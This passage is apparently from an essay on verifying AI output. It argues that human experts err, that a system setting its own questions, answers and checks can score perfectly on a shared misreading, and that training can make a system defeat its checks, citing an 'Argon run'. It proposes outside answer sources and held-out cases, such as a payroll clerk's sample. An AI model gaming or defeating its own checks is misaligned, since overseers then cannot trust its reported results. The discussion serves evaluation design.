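People are not a perfect outside standard either. Experts supplied wrong solutions for some of the physics problems in *TheoPhysEval* and found the mistakes only because an AI agent disagreed with them. Argyle and colleagues, who are wary of AI research, expect that people will soon be unable to evaluate AI output as fast as systems produce it, if they still can.

But a system that writes the questions, the answers and the check can repeat one misreading in all three and get a perfect score. Argyle and colleagues add that a language model gives no internal warning when it has failed. Training may also change a system in ways that defeat the check without anyone intending it, as the Argon run shows.

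A system can probably do nearly all the work of the procedure itself, including steps that people do badly or skip. But it cannot be the only source of the answers it is tested on, or of the purpose behind a question. Outside answers can come from a person, a laboratory experiment, a payroll record or a tool that another team wrote. The purpose has to come from the user or from a document such as a contract. Once somebody trains the system to pass the check, another party also needs to hold cases that the system cannot see.

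For an exact question, such as a matrix product, the outside party can be a user who runs a short program. For judgements about text, an outside party has to check again whenever something in the table above changes. If an assistant answers 200,000 questions about leave in a year, a payroll clerk might decide the correct answers to only 200 of them at the start and another 200 after each change, as long as nobody trains the assistant on the clerk's answers.
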